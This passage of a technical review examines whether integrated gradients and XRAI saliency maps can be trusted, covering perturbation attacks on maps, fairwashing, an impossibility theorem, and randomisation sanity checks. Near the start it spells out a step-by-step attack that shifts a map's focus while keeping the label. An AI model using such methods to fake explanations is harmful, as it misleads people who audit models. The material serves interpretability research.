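Even random changes disturbed the rankings. Each one moved every pixel value up or down by 8 at random, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For all three methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. But the overall shape of the maps hardly changed, so random noise should affect sums over regions less than pixel rankings, although the experiment didn't include XRAI.

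Deliberate attacks did much more damage. One attack works as follows:

1. Compute the map and measure how far its centre of mass has moved from where it was for the original photograph.
2. Change every pixel value by 0.5 in the direction that moves the centre further.
3. Undo any change that takes a pixel more than 8 from its original value.
4. Repeat 300 times and keep the image whose map moved furthest without changing the label.

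A similar attack on a photograph of a trailer truck moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

An attacker can even choose the whole map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for a changed image x̃ that minimises

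‖h(x̃) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖²

where h is the map, hᵗ the map the attacker wants, g the network's output and γ a weight. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second keeps the output steady. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. They attacked 100 photographs with each of six methods, including integrated gradients. Every label stayed the same, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

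Invisible changes can disturb a map partly because an image has so many pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues considered a network with a single nonlinear unit, whose output depends only on w·x, the weighted sum of the pixels. Moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the squared weights add up to 1, that sum can be as large as the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 168 for a stack of four Atari frames. Many tiny changes can therefore add up to a large change in w·x. Consistent with this, CIFAR-10 maps were harder to disturb than maps for ImageNet, whose photographs have more pixels. But in a one-unit network, all the gradients grow or shrink by the same factor, so the pixels keep their ranking. The ranking can change only if the network has several units that respond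 differently.

Dombrowski and colleagues add a geometric explanation. The images that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, as it does at the corners of ReLU, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot. They therefore proposed computing the map on a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth function. This largely restored the original maps of manipulated images. However, the map then explains the copy, and its integrated gradients add up to the change in the copy's output. Anyone who does this with a policy should check that the copy picks the same actions as the original.

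Another option is to train the network to produce stable maps. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes one such method, which adds a penalty when the integrated gradients of an image and its perturbed copy point in different directions. This produces a new network, so it doesn't help explain an already-trained agent.

Ghorbani and colleagues pointed out that a fragile map can still be correct. A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and that sensitivity differs between them. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) likewise argues that tests should separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the network. Whichever is at fault, a map of one frame may be a poor guide to the next, even if the two frames look the same. Recomputing the map on a few slightly noisy copies of the frame shows how much of it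 is stable.

### Pixels that never change in play

Changing the network can also change the map, even if the new network gives the same outputs on every real image. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows theoretically that someone can retrain a network in this way to produce misleading maps. This is possible because real images are a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations. The network's outputs on real images don't determine its gradients in directions that lead away from them, so those gradients can be almost anything.

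Games give a simple example, because parts of the screen never change. Suppose W is the brightness of a wall that is always white, so W = 1 on every frame, and two agents compute the logit for moving up as

2 × ball and 2 × ball + 5 × (W − 1)

The agents behave identically throughout the game. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the wall 0 for the first agent and 5 for the second. This can happen without tampering, because training frames in which W never varies can't determine its weight. With an average frame as the baseline, the wall scores 0 for both agents. The 5 is still meaningful, because the second agent would be less inclined to move up if someone painted the wall black.

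A pixel can also get a large score when it carries no information about what the agent needs to know. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists integrated gradients among the methods that assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity the network predicts. For example, a robot's camera might flicker, and its policy might correct for this by subtracting the brightness of a background patch from the brightness of the target. The patch gets a score because the policy uses it, but it contains no information about where the target is.

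### Different predictions, similar maps

Zhang, Chao and colleagues produced the opposite failure on chest X-rays in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2024). They trained two classifiers to detect five conditions and tested seven attribution methods, including integrated gradients and XRAI. For each of 202 test images, they searched for a small change that would reverse the classifier's prediction but leave the map unchanged.

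The classifiers' average AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.01. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0.01 means almost every comparison was wrong. Yet the maps hardly changed, with an average SSIM of at least 0.76. SSIM measures how alike two images are, and identical images score 1. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, one classifier's maps had an SSIM of 0.84 with both integrated gradients and XRAI.

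Zhang and colleagues also found that images altered to preserve the integrated gradients map often preserved the other methods' maps, so agreement between methods is little protection against such alterations. Agreement is unsurprising for XRAI, which starts from integrated gradients.

Completeness limits how closely an integrated gradients map can stay the same when the model's output changes. For one X-ray, the classifier's probability of atelectasis dropped from 67.1% to 2%. If the classifier computes that probability from a single logit, the logit fell by 4.6, so with a fixed baseline its attributions must add up to 4.6 less than before. Over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, that averages less than 0.0001 per pixel, and rescaling the colours could hide it. Printing the total next to the map would reveal the change. XRAI's ranking doesn't include the total, so its users need to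 keep the pixel scores as well.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they tried to make the maps resemble a square in the top right corner while keeping the predictions steady. The AUC stayed at 0.88. The maps' average SSIM with the originals was 0.51 or less, while their SSIM with the square was at least 0.82 for every method except Grad-CAM, which had 0.65. Grouping pixels into segments therefore didn't protect XRAI from this manipulation.

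The correlation between the changes in prediction and the changes in the map was at most 0.25 in the first test and 0.12 in the second. Low correlations are expected because a search selected the images for exactly this mismatch, so they don't show how often a map misleads on an ordinary X-ray.

The attack also worked, though less well, on a commercial prototype whose inner workings Zhang and colleagues couldn't see. They made the altered images using three models of their own. The prototype's average AUC fell by 8.6%, while its maps kept an SSIM above 0.88.

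Two radiologists then tried to pick out the altered image in 270 pairs and got 63 and 121 right. Guessing would get about 135 right, so neither result shows any ability to identify the altered image. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second radiologist did better because of greater experience. The lower score is too far below chance to be bad luck, and that reader may have noticed a difference but chosen the wrong image.

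### An attack on world-model agents

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on policies in *ARB4WM*, though they used neither integrated gradients nor XRAI. Their benchmark tests attacks on world-model agents, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use those predictions to learn how to act. In a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, they made nearly invisible changes to a 64 by 64 pixel frame and computed occlusion maps for four agents. Each map shows how much the agent's average action changes when a patch covers part of the frame.

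The target's share of the total score fell from 3.4% to 2.3%, averaged over the agents and five kinds of attack. The centre of the map moved away from the target for two agents and towards it for the other two. These results come from one frame of one task, and the experiment didn't compare the attacks with random noise. The attacks were also designed to disrupt the agents, so the maps may have changed because the policies' responses did. The experiment shows that tiny changes can move a policy's map, but not that they can do so while its behaviour stays the same.

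### An impossibility theorem

Attacks don't show whether maps are reliable on ordinary frames. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that integrated gradients has no general guarantee of reliability on those frames either. The proof considers a user who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed a little.

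Take a network with one pixel, whose brightness is 0.5 on the current frame, and a black baseline. Here are three possible networks, each of which follows straight lines between the brightness levels shown:

| Brightness | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 (current frame) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
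| Attribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

By completeness, the pixel's attribution is the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0. Networks 1 and 2 get the same attribution, but brightening the pixel raises one network's output and lowers the other's. Networks 1 and 3 respond identically to small changes, yet their attributions have opposite signs. The attribution depends on the output at the distant baseline, which is irrelevant to the user's question.

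The theorem extends this to networks with many features, under these assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.
- The baseline puts some weight on values of the feature outside the small range that the question is about. A black baseline meets this condition for any pixel that is bright enough.
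- The network could be any member of a rich set. For whatever behaviour the user has in mind within the small range, the set must include networks that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size qualify.

Under these assumptions, one can always build two networks with opposite behaviour near the current frame and the same attributions. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the map whether brightening a pixel would lower the output. The rule's sensitivity is the rate at which it answers "yes" when that is true, and its specificity is the rate at which it answers "no" when that is false. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in the worst case,

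specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the map and flips a coin gets 0.5 on both, which is as good as this limit allows. In general, a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the output would stay the same.

This result also applies to XRAI. Its segments don't depend on the network, so two networks with the same pixel scores get the same XRAI map. Averaging over black and white baselines doesn't help, because the theorem also covers averages over several baselines.

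The theorem concerns the worst case among all networks in the set, which training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied an average case, using the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. They proved that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. This result requires baselines whose average value of xⁿ lies between ½ and 1, so it doesn't apply to a black baseline. With a black baseline and n = 2, the sign is wrong when a lies between ½ and 1, which happens about 15% of the time.

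They also tested trained networks, including classifiers for three sets of small images. For randomly chosen pixels, they used each method to predict whether brightening or darkening the pixel would raise the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated gradients did little better than guessing on either question. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME also did little better than guessing on images, but they sometimes did much better on tabular data with few features.

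The image results are less damaging than they seem. Bilodeau and colleagues used only 20 integration steps, far fewer than Sotoudeh and Thakur found necessary, on average, for accurate scores on CIFAR-10 classifiers. A single random pixel also has little effect on the model's output for most images, and people usually read maps by region. But the theorem extends to groups of features, so reading by region doesn't restore the guarantee.

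### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues describe two ways around the problem. One is to restrict the question or the network. Plain gradients correctly answer questions about sufficiently small changes, and integrated gradients gives the right answer for a linear network. The other is to state the question precisely and run the network on changed inputs until the answer is clear.

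They worked out how many runs this takes. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature. With n random trials, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports an effect that isn't there. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. If the output can change ten times as fast, it takes 57 runs to pass 90%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary independently. For ten pixels under a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs.

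Many questions about a policy are narrow enough to test directly. For example, an investigator can check whether an agent would still move right on a particular frame if the score display were black. This takes a single run, which requires far less computation than an integrated gradients map. The result applies only to that frame and that change, and a black score display may itself be unlike anything the agent saw in training.

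## Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

Running a policy on a changed frame tests a claim about its output, but not whether a map reflects what the policy learned in training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this, the parameter randomisation test and the data randomisation test. Both remove what the network learned and check whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on image classifiers, and other researchers have since tested Atari agents.

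### Taking the learning away

The parameter randomisation test compares a trained network's map with the map after random numbers replace some or all of the weights. It comes in three versions:

- Full randomisation replaces every weight at once, which returns the network to an untrained state.
- Cascading randomisation replaces the output layer's weights, then also those of the layer below, and so on down to the input. The investigator computes a new map at every stage.
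- Single-layer randomisation replaces the weights of one layer and leaves the rest as trained, to find out how much the map depends on that layer.

Cascading randomisation would give four new maps for each frame on the four-layer Atari network of 2013. Adebayo and colleagues used 17 stages for Inception v3, the largest classifier in their main experiments, which was trained on ImageNet. They randomised one block of layers at a time, drawing the new weights from a narrow bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Drawing them from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

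The data randomisation test keeps the training but makes it meaningless:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7.
2. Train the same network design on the shuffled set until it gets more than 95% of the training images "right".
3. Compute maps for this network and for a normally trained one on the same test images, and compare them.

The network can only reach that accuracy by memorising individual images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. Its weights are trained, but they don't capture how images relate to labels. A map that doesn't change under this test can't be explaining that relation. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test only on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set showing clothing. An agent that learns from rewards has no labels to shuffle, so the parameter test is easier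 to apply to a policy.

Both tests can only rule a method out. Random noise generated from the network's weights would pass them, because it would change completely whenever the weights did, but it would explain nothing.

### The edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network or training data. Edges tend to lie on the object that a classifier names, so someone who knows that a photograph shows a bird may take the bird's outline for the reason behind the label "bird". The tests need numerical measures because a person can't tell an explanation from an edge drawing just by looking.

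Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity. One is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels by score in each map and compares the ranks. If d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks, n is the number of pixels and there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when both maps rank the pixels in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The researchers also computed it on absolute values, which treats a score of −0.5 like a score of 0.5. Their other two measures were the structural similarity index (SSIM) and a correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

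They calibrated the measures by comparing real maps of photographs with pure noise. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero for both plain gradients and integrated gradients.

### The bird that stayed visible

The result for integrated gradients on Inception v3 was mixed. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many of the network's blocks, the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird. SSIM, the histogram measure and the rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, as it did for plain gradients.

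Randomising single layers also left the shape of the object visible. In the shuffled-label test on digits, many scores changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake the map from the network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation.

Other methods gave clearer results. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed under both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed under the parameter test for any network used. In one example, where the task was to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray, the trained and random networks gave almost indistinguishable guided backpropagation maps.

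Whether integrated gradients passes the test depends on whether the map keeps the signs of the scores. The signed scores change completely when the weights do, but someone looking at a picture of absolute values may not notice that the network has lost everything it learned.

### Multiplying by the input

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Randomising the weights changes the gradient but not the distance. To see the effect, take a policy whose logit for moving up is linear, and a strip of four pixels with a black baseline. Each pixel's score is then its brightness times its weight:

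| Pixel | Brightness | Trained weight | Trained score | Random weight | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Wall | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Paddle | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Ball | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Ranked by the absolute value of its attribution, the ball comes first in both networks, followed by the paddle, the wall and the background. The rank correlation is 1, and both pictures show a vivid ball, a fainter paddle and almost nothing else. When the signs are kept, the correlation is −0.2. For the action of moving up, the ball has the largest positive attribution in the trained network and the largest negative attribution in the random one.

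The trained and random weights, which a plain gradient map would show, have little in common. The largest trained weight is on the background, and the largest random weight is on the wall. Both disappear from the integrated gradients maps because those pixels are black or nearly black.

Adebayo and colleagues also worked through the linear case. Their formula makes each score half of what completeness requires, but this doesn't affect the ranking. They confirmed the effect by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially when much of the image was black.

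### Edges without training

An untrained convolutional network can produce a map that traces the edges in an image, even when the map isn't multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLU and adds them up.

The same thing happens in a single row of pixels. Suppose four pixels of brightness 0.2 are followed by four of brightness 1, and the row continues evenly at both ends. The filter has the random weights −2, 1 and 0.5 for a pixel's left neighbour, the pixel itself and its right neighbour. In the evenly dark part, each unit computes 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1, and in the evenly bright part it computes −0.5. ReLU turns both into 0, so these units contribute no gradient. Only the two units next to the border are active, with values of 0.3 and 1.1. The gradients of the eight pixels are therefore

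0, 0, −2, −1, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0

and the map is blank except at the border. With other random weights, the flat areas can have a gradient too, but it is the same throughout each area, so the border usually still stands out. A game frame with flat colours and sharp outlines is exactly the kind of image in which an untrained filter would do this. Deep networks have many filters and layers, and Adebayo and colleagues suggested only that a similar principle may apply to them.

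### The reply from the inventors

The dispute over integrated gradients began before the full study, with the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. In it, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random and trained networks give maps that are similar both visually and numerically. They conjectured that the lower layers dominate the maps and that the architecture largely determines what those layers respond to. In support, they cited a finding that a random three-layer convolutional network preserves enough of a digit's shape for a simple classifier to misclassify only 2% of MNIST digits.

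Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, replied that the correlations were high because the analysis ignored the signs of the attributions and included pixels that match the baseline. Their reply covered only integrated gradients on MNIST.

Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, those pixels score zero whatever the weights are, so they tie for last place in every map of absolute values. That alone produces a high correlation. If a share p of the pixels score zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated, the rank correlation for a large image works out at

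ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

which is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect by simulation. In a game frame where 95% of the pixels match the baseline, two completely unrelated maps would have a correlation of 0.999. Anyone who runs the test on such frames should leave those pixels out.

When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps fell to zero. When they used absolute values and left out the black pixels, it dropped sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, then levelled off at around 0.4. They explained this remaining correlation by multiplying the same digits by two sets of random numbers, which gave an average correlation of 0.424. Chance alone would therefore give about 0.42 in this comparison, not zero. The calibration in the full 2018 study does not account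 for this because its noise was not multiplied by the image.

They also recommended drawing positive and negative scores in separate colours. As they randomised the network, parts of the digit in maps of a figure 8 flipped from positive to negative, and the sum of the scores approached zero because the random network no longer gave the original label a high score.

The reply addressed the workshop paper. The full study also reports signed correlations, and the two sides agree on those. The study uses photographs too, where few pixels match the baseline exactly, so shared zeros can't explain why the junco stayed visible, but multiplication by the input can. The two sides still disagree about how much the picture matters. Adebayo and colleagues argued that completeness doesn't change how people perceive a map, because a viewer can't see the sum of the scores. Sundararajan and Taly accepted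 that careless pictures lose information. They said they had shown only that the workshop paper failed to show attribution methods to be untrustworthy, not that the methods are trustworthy.

An investigator can use separate colours in the same way for a policy's map, and draw the map of a randomised copy of the policy beside it on the same colour scale. If both maps outline the same objects equally strongly, the outlines are weak evidence of what the policy learned in training.

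### Does XRAI inherit the dependence?

Kapishnikov and colleagues argued in 2019 that XRAI depends on what the network has learned if integrated gradients does, because XRAI takes integrated gradients scores as its input. They relied on Sundararajan and Taly's analysis for the claim that integrated gradients does.

If integrated gradients ignored the weights, XRAI would too, because it uses the network only to compute integrated gradients. But XRAI may not depend on the weights even if integrated gradients does. It averages the pixel scores over segments and then ranks the segments, and both steps discard information, so two networks with very different pixel scores can produce the same ranking.

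Kapishnikov and colleagues also compared a digit classifier trained on correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. The first network's map highlighted the digit's pixels, while the second's was scattered over the image. But these were integrated gradients maps with black and white baselines, not XRAI maps, and they compared them by eye.

This pair of baselines also suits digits unusually well, because nearly every pixel is black or white. X-rays and greyscale game frames contain more grey pixels, whose scores from the two baselines can cancel. In the strip of four pixels, the mid-grey paddle would score zero in both the trained and the random network, so the map would still depend partly on the image's pixel values, whatever the network had learned.

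### XRAI on chest X-rays

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* tested XRAI itself in 2020. The researchers trained Inception v3 classifiers to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) in one collection of chest X-rays and pneumonia in another. They checked how well each map located the disease and how much the map changed under cascading randomisation.

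They measured how well the maps located disease by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the doctors' outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. A perfect map scores 1. XRAI did best of the eight methods on both collections, with 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia. These scores are less impressive beside the 0.142 and 0.465 of a simple control, the average of all the outlines in the training and validation sets, which uses neither the network nor the patient's own X-ray.

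For the randomisation test, the researchers needed a level of similarity below which a map counts as changed. They took the trained classifier's maps for two randomly chosen X-rays, measured their SSIM, and averaged this over 50 such pairs. This average is the method's degradation threshold. The idea is that a map from a random network should resemble the original no more than a map of a different patient does. A method passes if the SSIM between its trained and fully randomised maps falls below the threshold:

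| Method | Pneumothorax, SSIM | Pneumothorax, threshold | Pneumonia, SSIM | Pneumonia, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| Plain gradients | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |

XRAI failed on both collections, by 0.183 and 0.077. Integrated gradients also failed on both, but by only 0.067 and 0.018. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by only 0.005 and guided backpropagation by only 0.004, and guided backpropagation stayed above its threshold until the last stage of randomisation. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than whether a method passed, and XRAI's gap on pneumothorax is one of the largest in the study.

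### Fixed borders

XRAI's segments probably account for part of its failure, although the study didn't test this. XRAI draws the segments from the image alone, so they are the same for the trained and the random network. It also gives the same rank to all pixels that enter the mask together. Each map therefore consists of uniform regions, many of which cover the same pixels in both maps.

SSIM rewards this. It compares two maps window by window and averages the results:

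SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + k) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + k))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two maps in the window, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and c and k are small constants that prevent division by zero. In a window where both maps are flat, the variances and covariance are zero, so the factors containing k cancel and SSIM depends only on the means. If a segment has the value 0.8 in one map and 0.4 in the other, the SSIM there is about 0.8, even though one value is twice the other.

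A window that crosses the border between two segments also scores well if both maps rise in the same direction. Suppose the two halves of the window have values of 0.2 and 0.8 in the trained map, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the random one. The SSIM is about 0.6. If the order of the two segments is reversed in the random map, the SSIM is about −0.6, so a large enough change in the ranking of segments would still lower the average.

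The threshold makes the test harder for a region method to pass. Two maps of the same X-ray share region borders whatever the weights are, which raises the SSIM that has to fall below the threshold. The threshold doesn't rise with it, because maps of different patients don't share borders.

But borders can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also compared the maps of two classifiers they had trained separately on the same images. These maps share borders too, yet XRAI's SSIM for them was only 0.643 on pneumothorax, barely above the threshold and lower than the 0.814 between the original network's map and a random network's. On pneumonia, the two trained networks' maps were more similar, as expected, with an SSIM of 0.836 compared with 0.723 for the random network. The study doesn't identify what else kept the random pneumothorax maps so similar to the original.

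Running XRAI on random pixel scores with the same segments would measure how much similarity comes from the segments alone. Comparing XRAI's rankings of the segments, instead of the finished pictures, would keep the segment borders from affecting the result.

The same study has evidence that XRAI does use the weights. On both collections, its maps located the disease significantly better with the trained classifier than with the random one. Integrated gradients also did better with the trained classifier on pneumothorax, but showed no significant difference on pneumonia. XRAI's maps therefore depend on training, though only weakly, at least on these images.

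### Tests from 2026

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) found the same split between signed scores and pictures. They randomised the last three layers of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, and compared maps for 566 photographs. For integrated gradients, the signed rank correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps was 0.10, but the SSIM was 0.58.

Their results also show how much the conclusion depends on the measure. They tested a method of their own, SplitLRP, which divides the network into two parts with no negative weights and passes relevance backwards through them. Its rank correlation was at least 0.999 in all four versions, so randomising those three layers barely changed the order of the pixels. But its SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56, lower than that of integrated gradients, so by that measure SplitLRP depends more on the weights than integrated gradients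 does.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, randomised ten layers chosen at random in each of several classifiers of cats and dogs. They defined degradation as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and the new map, so a higher value means that the map depends more on the weights:

| Classifier | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
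|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.688 | 0.788 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.713 | 0.848 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.803 | 0.890 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.668 | 0.729 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.722 | 0.740 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.800 | 0.832 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 0.801 | 0.785 |

Integrated gradients changed less than plain gradients in seven of the eight classifiers, as expected, because the method multiplies by the input. But most of the differences are small, and each figure comes from three runs of 32 images. The classifiers are also hard to compare because ten layers are a much larger part of ResNet-18 than of ResNet-101. The measure ignores the sign of the correlation, so a map in which every score changed sign would count as unchanged.

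The largest difference is between the two versions of ResNet-50. The integrated gradients maps from before and after randomisation had an average absolute correlation of about 0.29 for the version trained only on the cats and dogs, and below 0.01 for the version first trained on ImageNet. Integrated gradients can therefore look moderately or almost completely sensitive to the weights, depending on how the network was trained, so a result for one classifier is a poor guide to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Greater sensitivity didn't reliably make the maps more accurate. Across three image collections, Cedro and Chlebus found that pretraining did not consistently improve the match between the maps and human-drawn outlines.

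## How far can the randomisation tests be trusted?

A correct map can fail the randomisation tests by staying much the same when random weights replace the trained ones, and a useless map can pass them by changing completely. The evidence below comes from classifiers.

### One object in the picture

When an image shows a handwritten digit on a black background, a correct map for a trained classifier should highlight the digit, because there is nothing else to highlight. A random network may also respond more to the digit than to the background, so its map can look similar. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this similarity reveals little about the attribution method. They suspected the same problem in ImageNet, where a photograph typically shows one centred object that matches the label.

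One criticism of randomisation tests is that the choice of task confounds them. The test should measure how much the map depends on whether the network is trained or random. But the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images are explained, so it also affects the result. If every image contains a single object and the label depends on it, training can change the map only a little. The remedy is to compare trained and random networks within one task at a time, and to include tasks where a correct map should differ from a random network's.

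Yona and Greenfeld built three such tasks:

- In the half-digit task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- In the digit-and-shape task, some digits came with a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy.
- In the image-pair task, each input combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The network reached about 77% accuracy.

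Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now passed, as did plain gradients. Its maps for trained and random networks were clearly different. On the image pairs, the random network's map highlighted both photographs, while the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso.

Yona and Greenfeld did not test integrated gradients or XRAI, and they judged example maps by eye. Their results show that guided backpropagation can reflect training, but do not show that it does so in photographs of a single object.

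### What cascading randomisation leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. On three ImageNet classifiers, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and integrated gradients under cascading randomisation. But when they replaced each map's highest-scoring regions with blurred patches, guided backpropagation did substantially better than both. The second test isn't decisive either, because blurred patches also produce unusual images. Still, the conflict was large enough to need explaining.

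This is partly because cascading randomisation starts at the output, so the lower layers stay trained for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it. Integrated gradients should then give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation. In examples from a VGG-16 classifier, layer-wise relevance propagation still rated a lake surface, skin and grass as unimportant under five different sets of random upper weights.

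Strong responses also tend to survive. A unit in the lowest random layer multiplies the activations from below by random weights and adds them up. Suppose that n of these activations are each at least K times as large as any of m others, and that the n large ones make a positive total contribution. If the weights come from a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that the m small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

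½ − (1/π) × arctan(K × √(n/m))

For equal numbers of small and large activations and K = 5, this is about 6%. With four times as many small activations as large ones, it is 12%. So if the trained layers respond five times as strongly to a ball as to a wall, the ball will probably still dominate after the layers above them are randomised. This result covers a single unit. Binder and colleagues extended it from activations to map scores for some methods, including gradient times input, but not for integrated gradients.

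Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34 classifier, the new logits still correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar. The 2013 Atari network has no skip connections, but some larger policies do.

Randomising a network's layers from the input upwards destroys the trained responses at the start. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) compared this order with randomising from the output downwards, using two ImageNet classifiers. Randomising a single layer at either end reduced accuracy to chance. But the maps' SSIM generally fell faster when randomisation started at the input, and guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected in the other order, changed much more.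 The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

The order in which layers are randomised doesn't always matter. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports that its maps lost their structure after one layer was randomised, whether randomisation started at the input or the output end. A test that compares only the trained network with a fully randomised one doesn't depend on the order.

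### Why noisy maps do well

Similarity measures also reward noise. In the SSIM formula, two unrelated maps have a covariance of about zero, which reduces the second factor to

k / (σ₁² + σ₂² + k)

With variances of 0.04 and k = 0.0009, a common setting for scores between 0 and 1, this is about 0.01. Binder and colleagues proved that if the covariance can't be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. In their supplement, they proved similar results for the rank correlation and for a normalised squared difference.

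Noise can therefore hide a method's failure to respond to the weights. Suppose a method produces the same outline for every network and adds speckle that changes with the weights. If the speckle has nine times the variance of the outline, the correlation between two networks' maps is only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The method would appear to pass the test clearly, even though the only visible structure in its maps does not depend on the network.

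Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise. Integrated gradients maps are also noisy, but less so because the method averages gradients along a path. In Binder and colleagues' tests, the normalised squared difference between integrated gradients maps from trained and randomised networks was close to 2, the value for unrelated maps whose scores average zero. The drop in signed correlation that Adebayo and colleagues found for integrated gradients could therefore reflect sensitivity to what the network learned, noise or both.

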